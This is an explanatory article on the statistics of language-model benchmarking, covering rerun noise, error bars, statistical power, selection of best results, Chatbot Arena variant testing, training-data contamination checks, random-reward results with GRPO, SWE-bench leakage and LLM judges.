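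The 15 points are probably the gap between the best and worst runs. The caption to the paper's plot of the seed results mentions only "variation" of up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. Among 20 runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best and worst would typically differ by about 15. The figures in the results table are therefore the better guide.

The nine models' standard deviations across runs on AIME average 5.7 points, so the gap between two equally good models, each run once, has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces that to 2.5. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small, and report the mean and standard deviation. More runs don't reduce the data noise from having only 30 problems.

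Larger benchmarks are much less noisy. During development, the Olmo 3 team ran 14 models three times on each benchmark, and Lambert gives the average standard deviations in points. The last column multiplies these by 2.77 (1.96 × √2, because both scores are noisy) to give the gap between two single evaluations above which rerun noise is an unlikely explanation.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation | Gap that rerun noise rarely produces |
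|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 4.1 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| Omega | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| AIME 2024 (avg@32) | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| HumanEvalPlus | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| AgiEval | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| BigBenchHard | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (avg@10) | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| MBPPPlus | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| PopQA | 0.16 | 0.4 |

AIME looks stable here only because each evaluation averages 32 answers per problem. A single run would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. LiveCodeBench, a coding test, was also noisy until the team ran it ten times per model, which was practical because it has few prompts.

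*Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a similar pattern. The developers ran each model three times on every benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The average standard deviation was 3.1 points on AA-LCR-Ar, the noisiest benchmark, and at most 0.2 points on the large benchmarks.

Some benchmarks are too noisy to be useful for development, even with their full question sets. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared each benchmark's variation over the last 50 checkpoints of one training run with the differences between ten outside base models. It dropped yes-or-no tests such as BoolQ because models kept switching between mostly giving the more common answer and mostly giving the less common one.

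A standard deviation estimated from a few whole-run scores is imprecise, and even with ten runs it is typically off by about a quarter. Scores on individual questions give a much better estimate from the same data, because each question gives a separate measurement of how much the answers vary. In Wang's example of 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from whole-run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

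### Error bars that are too small

An interval based only on reruns omits data noise, but some well-known benchmarks publish such intervals. Messing names MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0 as examples, and notes that SWE-bench reports no interval. In its system cards, OpenAI computes intervals by resampling only the attempts at each problem, and warns that this can make them too narrow.

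Messing reanalysed 22,198 Terminal-Bench trials of 17 models on 89 tasks. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. No pair was clearly separated after allowing for the choice of tasks and for how each model's score depends on the scaffold. This allowance is right for claims about how the models would do on other tasks with other scaffolds, but a smaller one is enough for claims about these 89 tasks in one scaffold.

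In two other applications, where language models labelled text or judged its safety, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones. The usual calculation did not account for the choice of judge and prompt.

On small benchmarks, the formulas above can also fail because they assume that the error follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that their error bars are usually far too small below a few hundred questions. If a model solves 28 of 30 AIME problems, the usual formula gives an interval from 84% to 102%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that can't go above 100%, runs from 79% to 98%. If the model solves all 30, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

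The same failure can make a lead look significant. Suppose B solves five AIME problems that A misses, and A solves none that B misses. The paired formula gives B's 17-point lead a z-score of 2.45 and a p-value (the probability of so large a gap between equally good models) of 0.014. The exact sign test gives 0.06, because five fair coins all land on the same side one time in 16. Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the usual formulas with other frequentist or Bayesian methods and provide code for the Bayesian ones.

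An evaluator can test a whole evaluation procedure by comparing a model with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. The evaluator collects two independent sets of answers from one model, then marks and analyses them as in a real comparison. The difference between the two sets should be zero within its error. If such tests often give "significant" differences, the error bars are too small.

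### How many questions a given gap needs

A test that can detect a 3-point gap only half the time is a poor way to look for one. The probability of detecting a real gap of a given size is called power, and a common target is 80%. To reach it at the usual significance level, the true gap $\delta$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The required number of questions is therefore

$$N^{*}=\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^{2},$$

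where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' marks on a question. In the worked example $\sigma_D^2$ is 0.19, so detecting a true 3-point gap takes about 1,650 questions with one answer each. If 80% of the variance is prediction noise, sampling 16 answers per question lowers this to about 410. If 80% is data noise, at least 1,300 questions are necessary however many answers the evaluator samples.

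Wang's rule of thumb gives approximate limits for familiar benchmarks, with one answer per question and a paired comparison. The accuracies are illustrative.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | Smallest significant gap | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 50% | 18 | 26 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 75% | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 80% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
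| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 70% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the 80% standard to two public leaderboards. A pair of models counts as unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size. The first dataset covered five small open models from 2023 and 2024 on four tests, which gives 40 pairs across the tests.

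| Gap in points | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 | 10 | 4 |
| over 5 | 23 | 0 |

Of the 40 pairs, 11 were unresolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models were unresolved, even though the benchmark has 12,032 questions.

An unresolved difference can still be statistically significant, because resolving it requires a z-score of 2.8, while significance requires only 1.96. The eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro were unresolved, but they were 0.86 points apart with a z-score of about 2.7, which most researchers would accept as a real difference. The other three unresolved pairs differed by 0.22 points or less and were not significant. These data therefore give little support for the order of models separated by a few tenths of a point, but they support many neighbouring ranks well.

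In Kotawala's data, Miller's unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test, close to the factor of two that Wang's rule implies. Some power calculators base the sample size on the variance of one model's score, so a user who then applies the standard correction for pairing ends up with half the questions needed.

### Related questions

The formulas treat questions as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones, such as several questions about one passage. If a model does well on one question in a group, it will probably do well on the others, so ten related questions give less information than ten unrelated ones. Kaplan's test, for example, has 30 questions, each in six wordings. Treating the 180 prompts as independent could make the standard error up to 2.4 times too small, so Kaplan resamples questions together with all their wordings.

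When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects, the number of unresolved model pairs rose from four to six. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. Grouping raised the requirement to 13,621 because the lead was concentrated in a few subjects. The lead is secure on MMLU-Pro's own mix of subjects but might be quite different on another mix. Fourteen groups are few for estimating this effect, and other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine pairs unresolved.

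### Picking the best of several results

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates it. If $K$ equally good checkpoints have scores with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score exceeds the true value on average by

$$\operatorname{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]\times\sigma,$$

where each $Z$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The first factor is 0.8 for three checkpoints, 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty. If a developer tests ten equal checkpoints once each on AIME, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the winner will look almost 9 points better than it is. A baseline that the developer ran only once gets no such bonus.

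Selection also has a real benefit when the checkpoints differ in quality. Lambert recommends trying several training settings and seeds and keeping the best model, but warns against mistaking lucky evaluation noise for improvement. Suppose the true quality of ten checkpoints and the evaluation noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the winner will score 2.2 points above the typical checkpoint, and half of that lead will reflect a real difference in quality.

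To find out how much of the chosen checkpoint's measured advantage is real, the developer can evaluate it again and report only the new result. Generating new answers to the same questions removes the advantage that came from lucky sampling. Using new questions also removes any advantage from choosing a checkpoint that happened to suit the old ones.

Reporting the best of several runs inflates scores in the same way, especially for models whose scores vary a lot between runs. With the best of three, a model whose runs have a standard deviation of 6 points gains 5 points, while one with a standard deviation of 2 gains less than 2. *AutoLab* (2026), which tests agents on long research and engineering tasks, therefore reports both the average and the best of three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and less than half the variation of the other models in the top five, so ranking by best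 run alone would have understated its lead.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, which scores models from users' votes on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several anonymous variants and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

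To show that testing several versions of a model could raise its score, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is within the expected noise. The experiment shows that one copy can rank several places above an identical one by chance, but it used too few copies to show how much a company gains from testing 27 versions.

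Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the gain from testing multiple variants, but their paper reports the result inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical comment on the simulation, objects that it only draws numbers from a normal distribution, so the chosen variance determines the result.

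Messing's estimates explain much of the disagreement. Messing calculated that picking the best of 27 equally strong variants would add 45 points, using Arena matches with a median of 163 votes per model. At 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the live leaderboard, the projected gain is 10 points, close to LMArena's figure. Noise falls with the square root of the number of votes, so luck alone produces a large gain only when scores are based on few votes.

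LMArena is therefore probably right that luck adds little to a well-tested model's score, but a gain of 10 points can still reorder closely ranked models. New votes correct only for luck. If the variants really differ, a company that tests 27 of them can find the one that best suits Arena's voters and keep that advantage. LMArena regards this as helping providers find their best models. Singh and colleagues reply that it is unfair when only some providers can do it, and that suiting Arena's voters isn't the same as being better in general. They propose publishing every tested variant's score and limiting how many a provider can test at once.

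Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena runs the leaderboard. To interpret a published score, a reader needs to know how many variants the developer tried and whether the score includes the votes used to choose the best one.

### Testing many benchmarks at once

The more benchmarks a paper uses to compare two models, the more likely it is to find a significant gap by chance. If the models are equally good and the benchmarks are independent, the probability of at least one gap significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, with ten benchmarks and 64% with twenty. A claim that a new model "wins on three of twenty benchmarks" is therefore weak evidence unless the authors chose those three in advance.

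The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten benchmarks, a gap is significant only if its p-value is below 0.005, which means a z-score above about 2.8. Across Kotawala's 40 pairs, the correction raises the required z-score to 3.2 and roughly doubles the number of questions needed, so the number of unresolved pairs rises from 11 to 14.

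Repeatedly checking one comparison creates the same problem. An evaluator who adds runs until the gap becomes significant will find a winner between equal models far more than 5% of the time. Fixing the number of questions and runs before looking at the results avoids this. Leaderboards that update continuously can't fix these numbers in advance, and Kotawala finds that a test that stays valid under constant checking needs about twice as many questions.

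Several benchmarks can also strengthen a claim when their results agree. Wang suggests combining the z-scores, with a weight $w_i$ for each benchmark:

$$\bar z=\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

If B leads A on four benchmarks with z-scores of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, none is significant alone. With equal weights, the combined z-score is 2.8, which is good evidence that B is better overall. A plain average of the four scores can obscure this evidence because it gives a noisy benchmark with 100 questions as much weight as a precise one with 10,000.

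The combined score has to include every benchmark the researchers ran to avoid reintroducing the selection problem. Biases can also accumulate in the combined score as readily as real differences do.

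## Checking whether the test questions were in the training data

A model can have a statistically significant lead because it saw test questions during training. Repeating the benchmark won't reveal this, because a model that has memorised an answer tends to give it in every run.

### How test questions get into the training data

The simplest way for test questions to get into training data is through the web, where developers gather pre-training text and benchmark authors publish their questions, often with solutions. For coding benchmarks, the answer may be online before the benchmark exists. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public repositories. Release notes can also leak part of an answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests require a parameter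 called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the task description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software it was repairing, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Post-training data can also contain test questions. Developers often have a model write new problems based on existing ones, and if the examples include test questions, the new problems may be close copies with different names or numbers. Preference data includes test questions when its prompts come from a benchmark. Some methods train on test questions openly. Test-time reinforcement learning, for example, uses the test prompts without their answers and rewards the model for giving the answer that appears most often among its own samples.

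Removing the exact test questions from the training data may not be enough to make a benchmark score reliable. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the training and test questions of MATH, the source of MATH500, are so similar. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning on benchmarks' training questions scored nearly the same as models trained on the test questions. When training on the test questions barely raises scores further, a good score on unseen test questions is weak evidence that the model can handle questions unlike those it trained on.

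Repeatedly choosing checkpoints by their score on a public test also fits the model to that test, even when none of the test's questions are in the training data. Searching the training data or checking what the model has memorized won't reveal this, so evaluators have to test the model on new questions to detect it.

### Why leakage doesn't cancel

Suppose a model could solve a share $s$ of a benchmark's questions without having seen them. A share $m$ of the questions leaked, and $r$ is the chance that the model recalls the answer to a leaked question it couldn't otherwise solve. Its score is then

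$$\text{score}=s+m\,r\,(1-s).$$

Here are three invented comparisons:

| Comparison | Model | $s$ | $m$ | $r$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different families | A | 50% | 40% | 80% | 66% |
| | B | 50% | 0% | – | 50% |
| Same base, better recall | before training | 50% | 40% | 30% | 56% |
| | after training | 50% | 40% | 80% | 66% |
| Same base, better skill | before training | 50% | 40% | 80% | 66% |
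| | after training | 70% | 40% | 80% | 80% |

Models from different families are trained on different text, so $m$ can differ greatly between them. In the first comparison, this difference alone gives A a lead of 16 points.

Two checkpoints with the same base have seen the same pre-training text, but post-training can change how often the model recalls what it memorised. For example, it may teach the model to put a remembered answer in the box that the marking program reads. In the second comparison, this kind of change raises the score by 10 points with no improvement in skill. Leakage can also hide real progress. In the third comparison, a true gain of 20 points shows up as about 14, because the model was already recalling many of the answers it later learned to work out.

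### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. An evaluator breaks each question into sequences of perhaps ten words and looks for the same sequences in the training text. Fuzzy matching allows for small differences.

This check misses translations, paraphrases and copies with new numbers, and it can wrongly flag stock phrases. A match also doesn't prove that the model remembers the question. The biggest obstacle is that most developers don't publish their training data. Tu and colleagues recommend the check but left fuzzy matching out of their own study, partly for this reason. Someone who post-trains an open model can still search their own post-training data, which is the difference in training between the new checkpoint and its base.

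Benchmark creators can make leaks easier to prevent by adding a canary string, a unique code that marks a file as test material. The string works only if people who copy the questions also copy the string, and if developers remove the files that contain it from their training data.

### Asking the model to finish the question

Wu and colleagues used a test that needs no access to the training data. They cut off each question partway through and had the model continue the text with greedy decoding. They then measured how often the model reproduced the missing words exactly and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

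One MATH500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks how many such $n$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B invented a different question, about divisors. The table shows the results when the models saw the first 60% of each question.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact completion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, right answer | Llama3.1-8B, exact completion | Llama3.1-8B, right answer |
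|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen many of the MATH500 and AMC problems. On AIME 2024, it scored 13.3% whether it saw the whole question or only 80%, 60% or 40% of it. The model showed almost no recall of Minerva, a public benchmark from 2022, so a benchmark's age alone doesn't prove that a model memorised it.

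Llama's 2.4% on the cut-off MATH500 questions is weak evidence that it hadn't memorised them. In this setup, the base model answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly, so it would have scored near zero on the cut-off ones even if it had memorised them. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It answered 43.6% of the complete questions and 15.0% of the cut-off ones, keeping about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% and 53.6%, keeping about three quarters.

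A completion test can wrongly suggest contamination when the prompt includes too much of the question. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 exactly and Llama3.1-8B completed three, although the contest took place after both models were released. Given 60%, neither model completed any. AIME problems often end in stock wording, which a model can guess.

Post-training can also hide memorised questions from this test. Given 60% of each MATH500 question, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the questions exactly, but the post-trained Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8%. The post-trained model has probably still memorised the questions but is less likely to continue a user's text. A low completion rate for a post-trained model therefore doesn't show that it is free of contamination, and evaluators should test the base model when they can. The test also misses contamination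 when a model has memorised a solution but not the exact wording of the question.

Tu and colleagues repeated the test and found the same pattern with somewhat lower numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 41.2% of the MATH500 questions and answered 44.4%, and it again completed no AIME 2025 problems. Their Llama model completed 3.0% on MATH500. Qwen's MATH500 completion rate was 13 points lower than in the original test, which suggests that the exact figure depends on details of the setup.

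They also checked whether Qwen models are good at finishing questions in general, using factual questions from SimpleQA. With 80% of each question visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% exactly, Qwen2.5-32B 23.1% and Llama 19.9%, so Qwen had no general advantage. This control can't rule out that a maths model is especially good at predicting maths questions, which tend to be more formulaic. The zero scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench are better evidence against that explanation, because those are maths questions too.

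### Comparing old questions with new or rewritten ones

A model that does much worse on new questions than on old ones may have benefited from leakage or repeated tuning. AIME seems well suited to this comparison because it has new problems every year. In Tu and colleagues' standardised runs, with 32 answers per problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 53.2% on AIME 2024 and 39.0% on AIME 2025.

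But all 39 models in their results did worse on AIME 2025, which suggests that its problems were harder. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 5.4% to 0.4% in Wu and colleagues' runs, although its base model had shown no sign of having memorized the 2024 problems. This is only weak evidence, because 5.4% amounts to fewer than two problems. A model's scores on two sets of 30 equally hard problems can also easily differ by 10 points by chance.

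Answer lengths don't settle whether the test questions were in the training data. The median answer from Qwen3-8B in thinking mode grew from about 14,800 tokens on AIME 2024 to 18,300 on AIME 2025. This could be because the 2025 problems are harder, or because the model had memorized some of the 2024 problems and needed fewer tokens to solve them.

A change in difficulty affects every model, so it is more useful to check whether one model's lead over another persists on the new questions. DeepScaleR-1.5B led DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model it was built from, by 7.4 points on AIME 2024 and 6.5 on AIME 2025, so leakage of the 2024 problems probably doesn't explain its gain. AIME 2025 is itself no longer a fresh test for models whose developers collected training data after February 2025.

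Rewriting old questions keeps the difficulty more stable than using new ones, but a model may have memorised the method from a leaked solution and apply it to the new numbers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in common benchmark questions. When they changed the story around the numbers, it stopped writing Python code, its usual method. A rewrite can also make a question harder by accident, so someone has to check the new versions.

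### Random rewards that raised test scores

The best-known puzzle about contamination comes from Shao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on maths problems and replaced the usual reward with increasingly useless ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
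| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the useless rewards, or got worse. Part of Qwen's gain comes from a badly prompted baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this argument about this kind of result, and *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a 19.4-point gain from an irrelevant prompt alone. But a badly prompted baseline doesn't explain how random rewards could change the score at all.

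The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is part of the explanation. It samples several answers to each question, then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. With random rewards, these updates should cancel out on average. But GRPO also has a clipping rule, which discards further updates in the same direction once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%.

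Wu and colleagues show why training on random rewards with clipping tends to favour tokens that were already likely. For a token that starts at a probability of 50%, clipping sets limits of 40% and 60%. Outside that range, only pushes back towards it count, so clipping pulls the token back from either side. For a token that starts at 85%, the limits are 68% and 102%. Its probability can't reach the upper limit, so clipping never pulls it down, but still pulls it up if it falls below 68%.

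Shao and colleagues argue that in Qwen's case this was a useful habit of reasoning in Python code, although the model couldn't run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, and answers with code had been more accurate from the start. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

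But code can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped working, but rewarding wrong answers raised MATH500 scores as much as before. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that useless rewards also helped a Llama model, which almost never wrote code, on two kinds of logic task.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues emphasise the role of the algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards using two algorithms without GRPO's biases, and its performance stayed flat. With GRPO, performance rose with one random seed and fell with another. They also tested GRPO on a problem without language, a choice between two equally good options, and it drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start. Their results explain why the score can change without any useful reward, but not why the change was so often an improvement for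 Qwen on MATH500.

### What the arithmetic experiment settles

Wu and colleagues argue that GRPO strengthened the habit of recalling memorised answers. To test this on questions that couldn't have been in the training data, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. The problems take 1 to 20 steps and use whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for validation. The answers are often long decimals, which the model would almost never get exactly right, so they gave partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$, the reward was

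$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives 99.6, the reward is about 0.80.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced small gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model learning the format. These gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. With inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, performance quickly collapsed.

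The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning with correct rewards can teach a model something it hasn't memorised. Wu and colleagues also conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the MATH500 gains from random rewards, but this is less secure because arithmetic differs from MATH500 in more than contamination. A MATH500 problem requires the model to find a method, so strengthening a good habit can help, whereas an arithmetic expression already specifies the steps. If Shao and colleagues' explanation is right, we would therefore also expect little gain on arithmetic, with or without contamination.

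The evidence from token probabilities has the same problem. Wu and colleagues found that the model gave the numbers in its answers high probabilities on MATH500 and more varied probabilities on ten-step arithmetic. Memorization would explain this, but a model would also assign lower probabilities to the digits in a long decimal than to the answer to an easy problem it had never seen. The inverted-reward result doesn't contradict *Spurious Rewards*, because Shao and colleagues rewarded one plausible wrong answer per question, and that answer might be close to the right one.

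A better test would give the model trained with random rewards new word problems as hard as those in MATH500. The closest available evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, whose random rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. This fits the contamination explanation, but the difference is only about two problems, and the 2025 problems were probably harder.

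*Exploration vs Exploitation* defends experiments of this kind by arguing that its training questions don't come from any source listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That doesn't answer the objection, because training on unrelated questions could still make a model better at recalling the test answers. In October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* reviewed the competing explanations and called the question open. It adds a third explanation, that stronger models benefit from random rewards regardless of model family, with some evidence from models other than Qwen.

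The evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised much of MATH500 is much stronger than the evidence that this memorisation caused most of the gain from random rewards. Whatever the cause, if random rewards can add 21 points, a gain of that size on MATH500 with Qwen2.5 is poor evidence that a new method taught the model mathematics.

### Contaminated coding benchmarks in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had access to the reference solution and up to 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. For the strongest cases, a separate judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

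All three models reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task when given a short piece of the task's description. Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini, given only a task's ID, produced the fix with the correct line numbers.

These examples prove that leakage happened, but OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorized, so we can't tell how much leakage raised any model's score or whether it changed the ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI also presented evidence against its own model, which makes the basic finding more credible.

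Leakage matters more when the tests are faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention. A working solution fails if it gives the function another name, which favors models that have memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

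OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same method found fewer and milder leaks and no model reproduced a complete fix. It withdrew that recommendation after a later audit found about 30% of the tasks broken. By then, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A pass rate that high is suspicious in itself. OpenAI's automated review, the more conservative of its two counts, classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6%, so this model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the total. Overly weak tests can explain at most 4.1 percentage points of that. The model passed the rest, at least 3.6% of the total or about 26 tasks, despite a misleading or incomplete description or overly strict tests. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered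 the fix or found it online, as Cursor observed in its own runs.

### What fresh, private and generated tests cost

Scores on a replacement benchmark can't be compared with earlier scores on the leaked one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, moved its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that the old benchmark has 500 tasks, all in Python, while the new one's public set has 731 in four languages. To connect the two sets of scores, an evaluator has to run several of the same models on both benchmarks, which becomes impossible once companies withdraw the older models.

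New tests are often small. Moving from MATH500 to the latest AIME reduces the risk of leakage but leaves only 30 problems, too few to detect most differences between good models. Combining several new contests helps, as long as they all took place after the developers of both models finished collecting training data.

A private test can stay out of training data for longer, but outsiders can't inspect its questions or repeat the results. OpenAI's audits also show that many faults can survive even in a widely used benchmark, and fewer people look for them in a private one. OpenAI nevertheless favours tests that experts write privately, such as its own GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade the work. A test is also hard to keep private when the models run on a company's servers, because every evaluation sends the questions to that company. The evaluator then relies on the company's promise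 not to train on them.

Tests generated by a program avoid several of these problems, because the program can produce thousands of new questions for every evaluation and anyone can inspect it. But programs can generate only certain kinds of question, and a high score on generated arithmetic doesn't show that a model can solve word problems. A model can also learn the pattern of the questions without seeing any particular one in advance.

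For most comparisons, the practical approach is to use an old test and a new one together. Tu and colleagues recommend screening every benchmark for contamination and including at least one that shows no sign of it. The old test allows comparison with published results, and the new one provides the main evidence for a claim about skill. The baseline has to be run on both, because without its score on the new test nobody can tell whether a lead over it on the old test still holds.

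## Using a language model as judge

Evaluators usually use LLM judges to score responses to open-ended requests. These judges are cheap and agree with people fairly often, but each has its own biases. If a judge's biases favor one model's writing style, they can determine which model wins.

### From verdicts to a score

MT-Bench, from 2023, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The judge marks each of a model's answers from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average.

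AlpacaEval 2 has 805 everyday requests. The judge sees the tested model's answer next to one from a fixed baseline model and picks the better one. In the usual setup, which Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, describe, the same 2023 version of GPT-4 is both the baseline and the judge. The win rate of model $m$ over $N$ requests is

$$\text{win rate}(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}P(\text{judge prefers }m\text{'s answer to request }x).$$

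If the judge's probabilities for three requests are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate is 60%.

The original Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena's users. The judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer twice, once in each order, and decides whether one is much better, one is slightly better, or the two are about equal. A statistical model turns these verdicts into a win rate.

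A judge that marks answers one at a time may be strict or lenient, but this cancels out in a comparison if the judge is equally strict with every model. If the judge sees two answers together, it doesn't need a fixed standard, but the order of the answers may affect its verdict.

### How often judges agree with people

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model judges on 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers that human experts had also compared. When the experts preferred one answer, the judges picked the same one 79% to 85% of the time. In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, two people agreed with each other about as often.

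Judges also cost far less than people. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) puts the cost of a comparison at about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, including judging each pair in both orders. At those prices, judging all 805 AlpacaEval requests would cost about $0.80 with Gemini or $12 with Claude.

Some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach if each gave their usual mix of verdicts at random:

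$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

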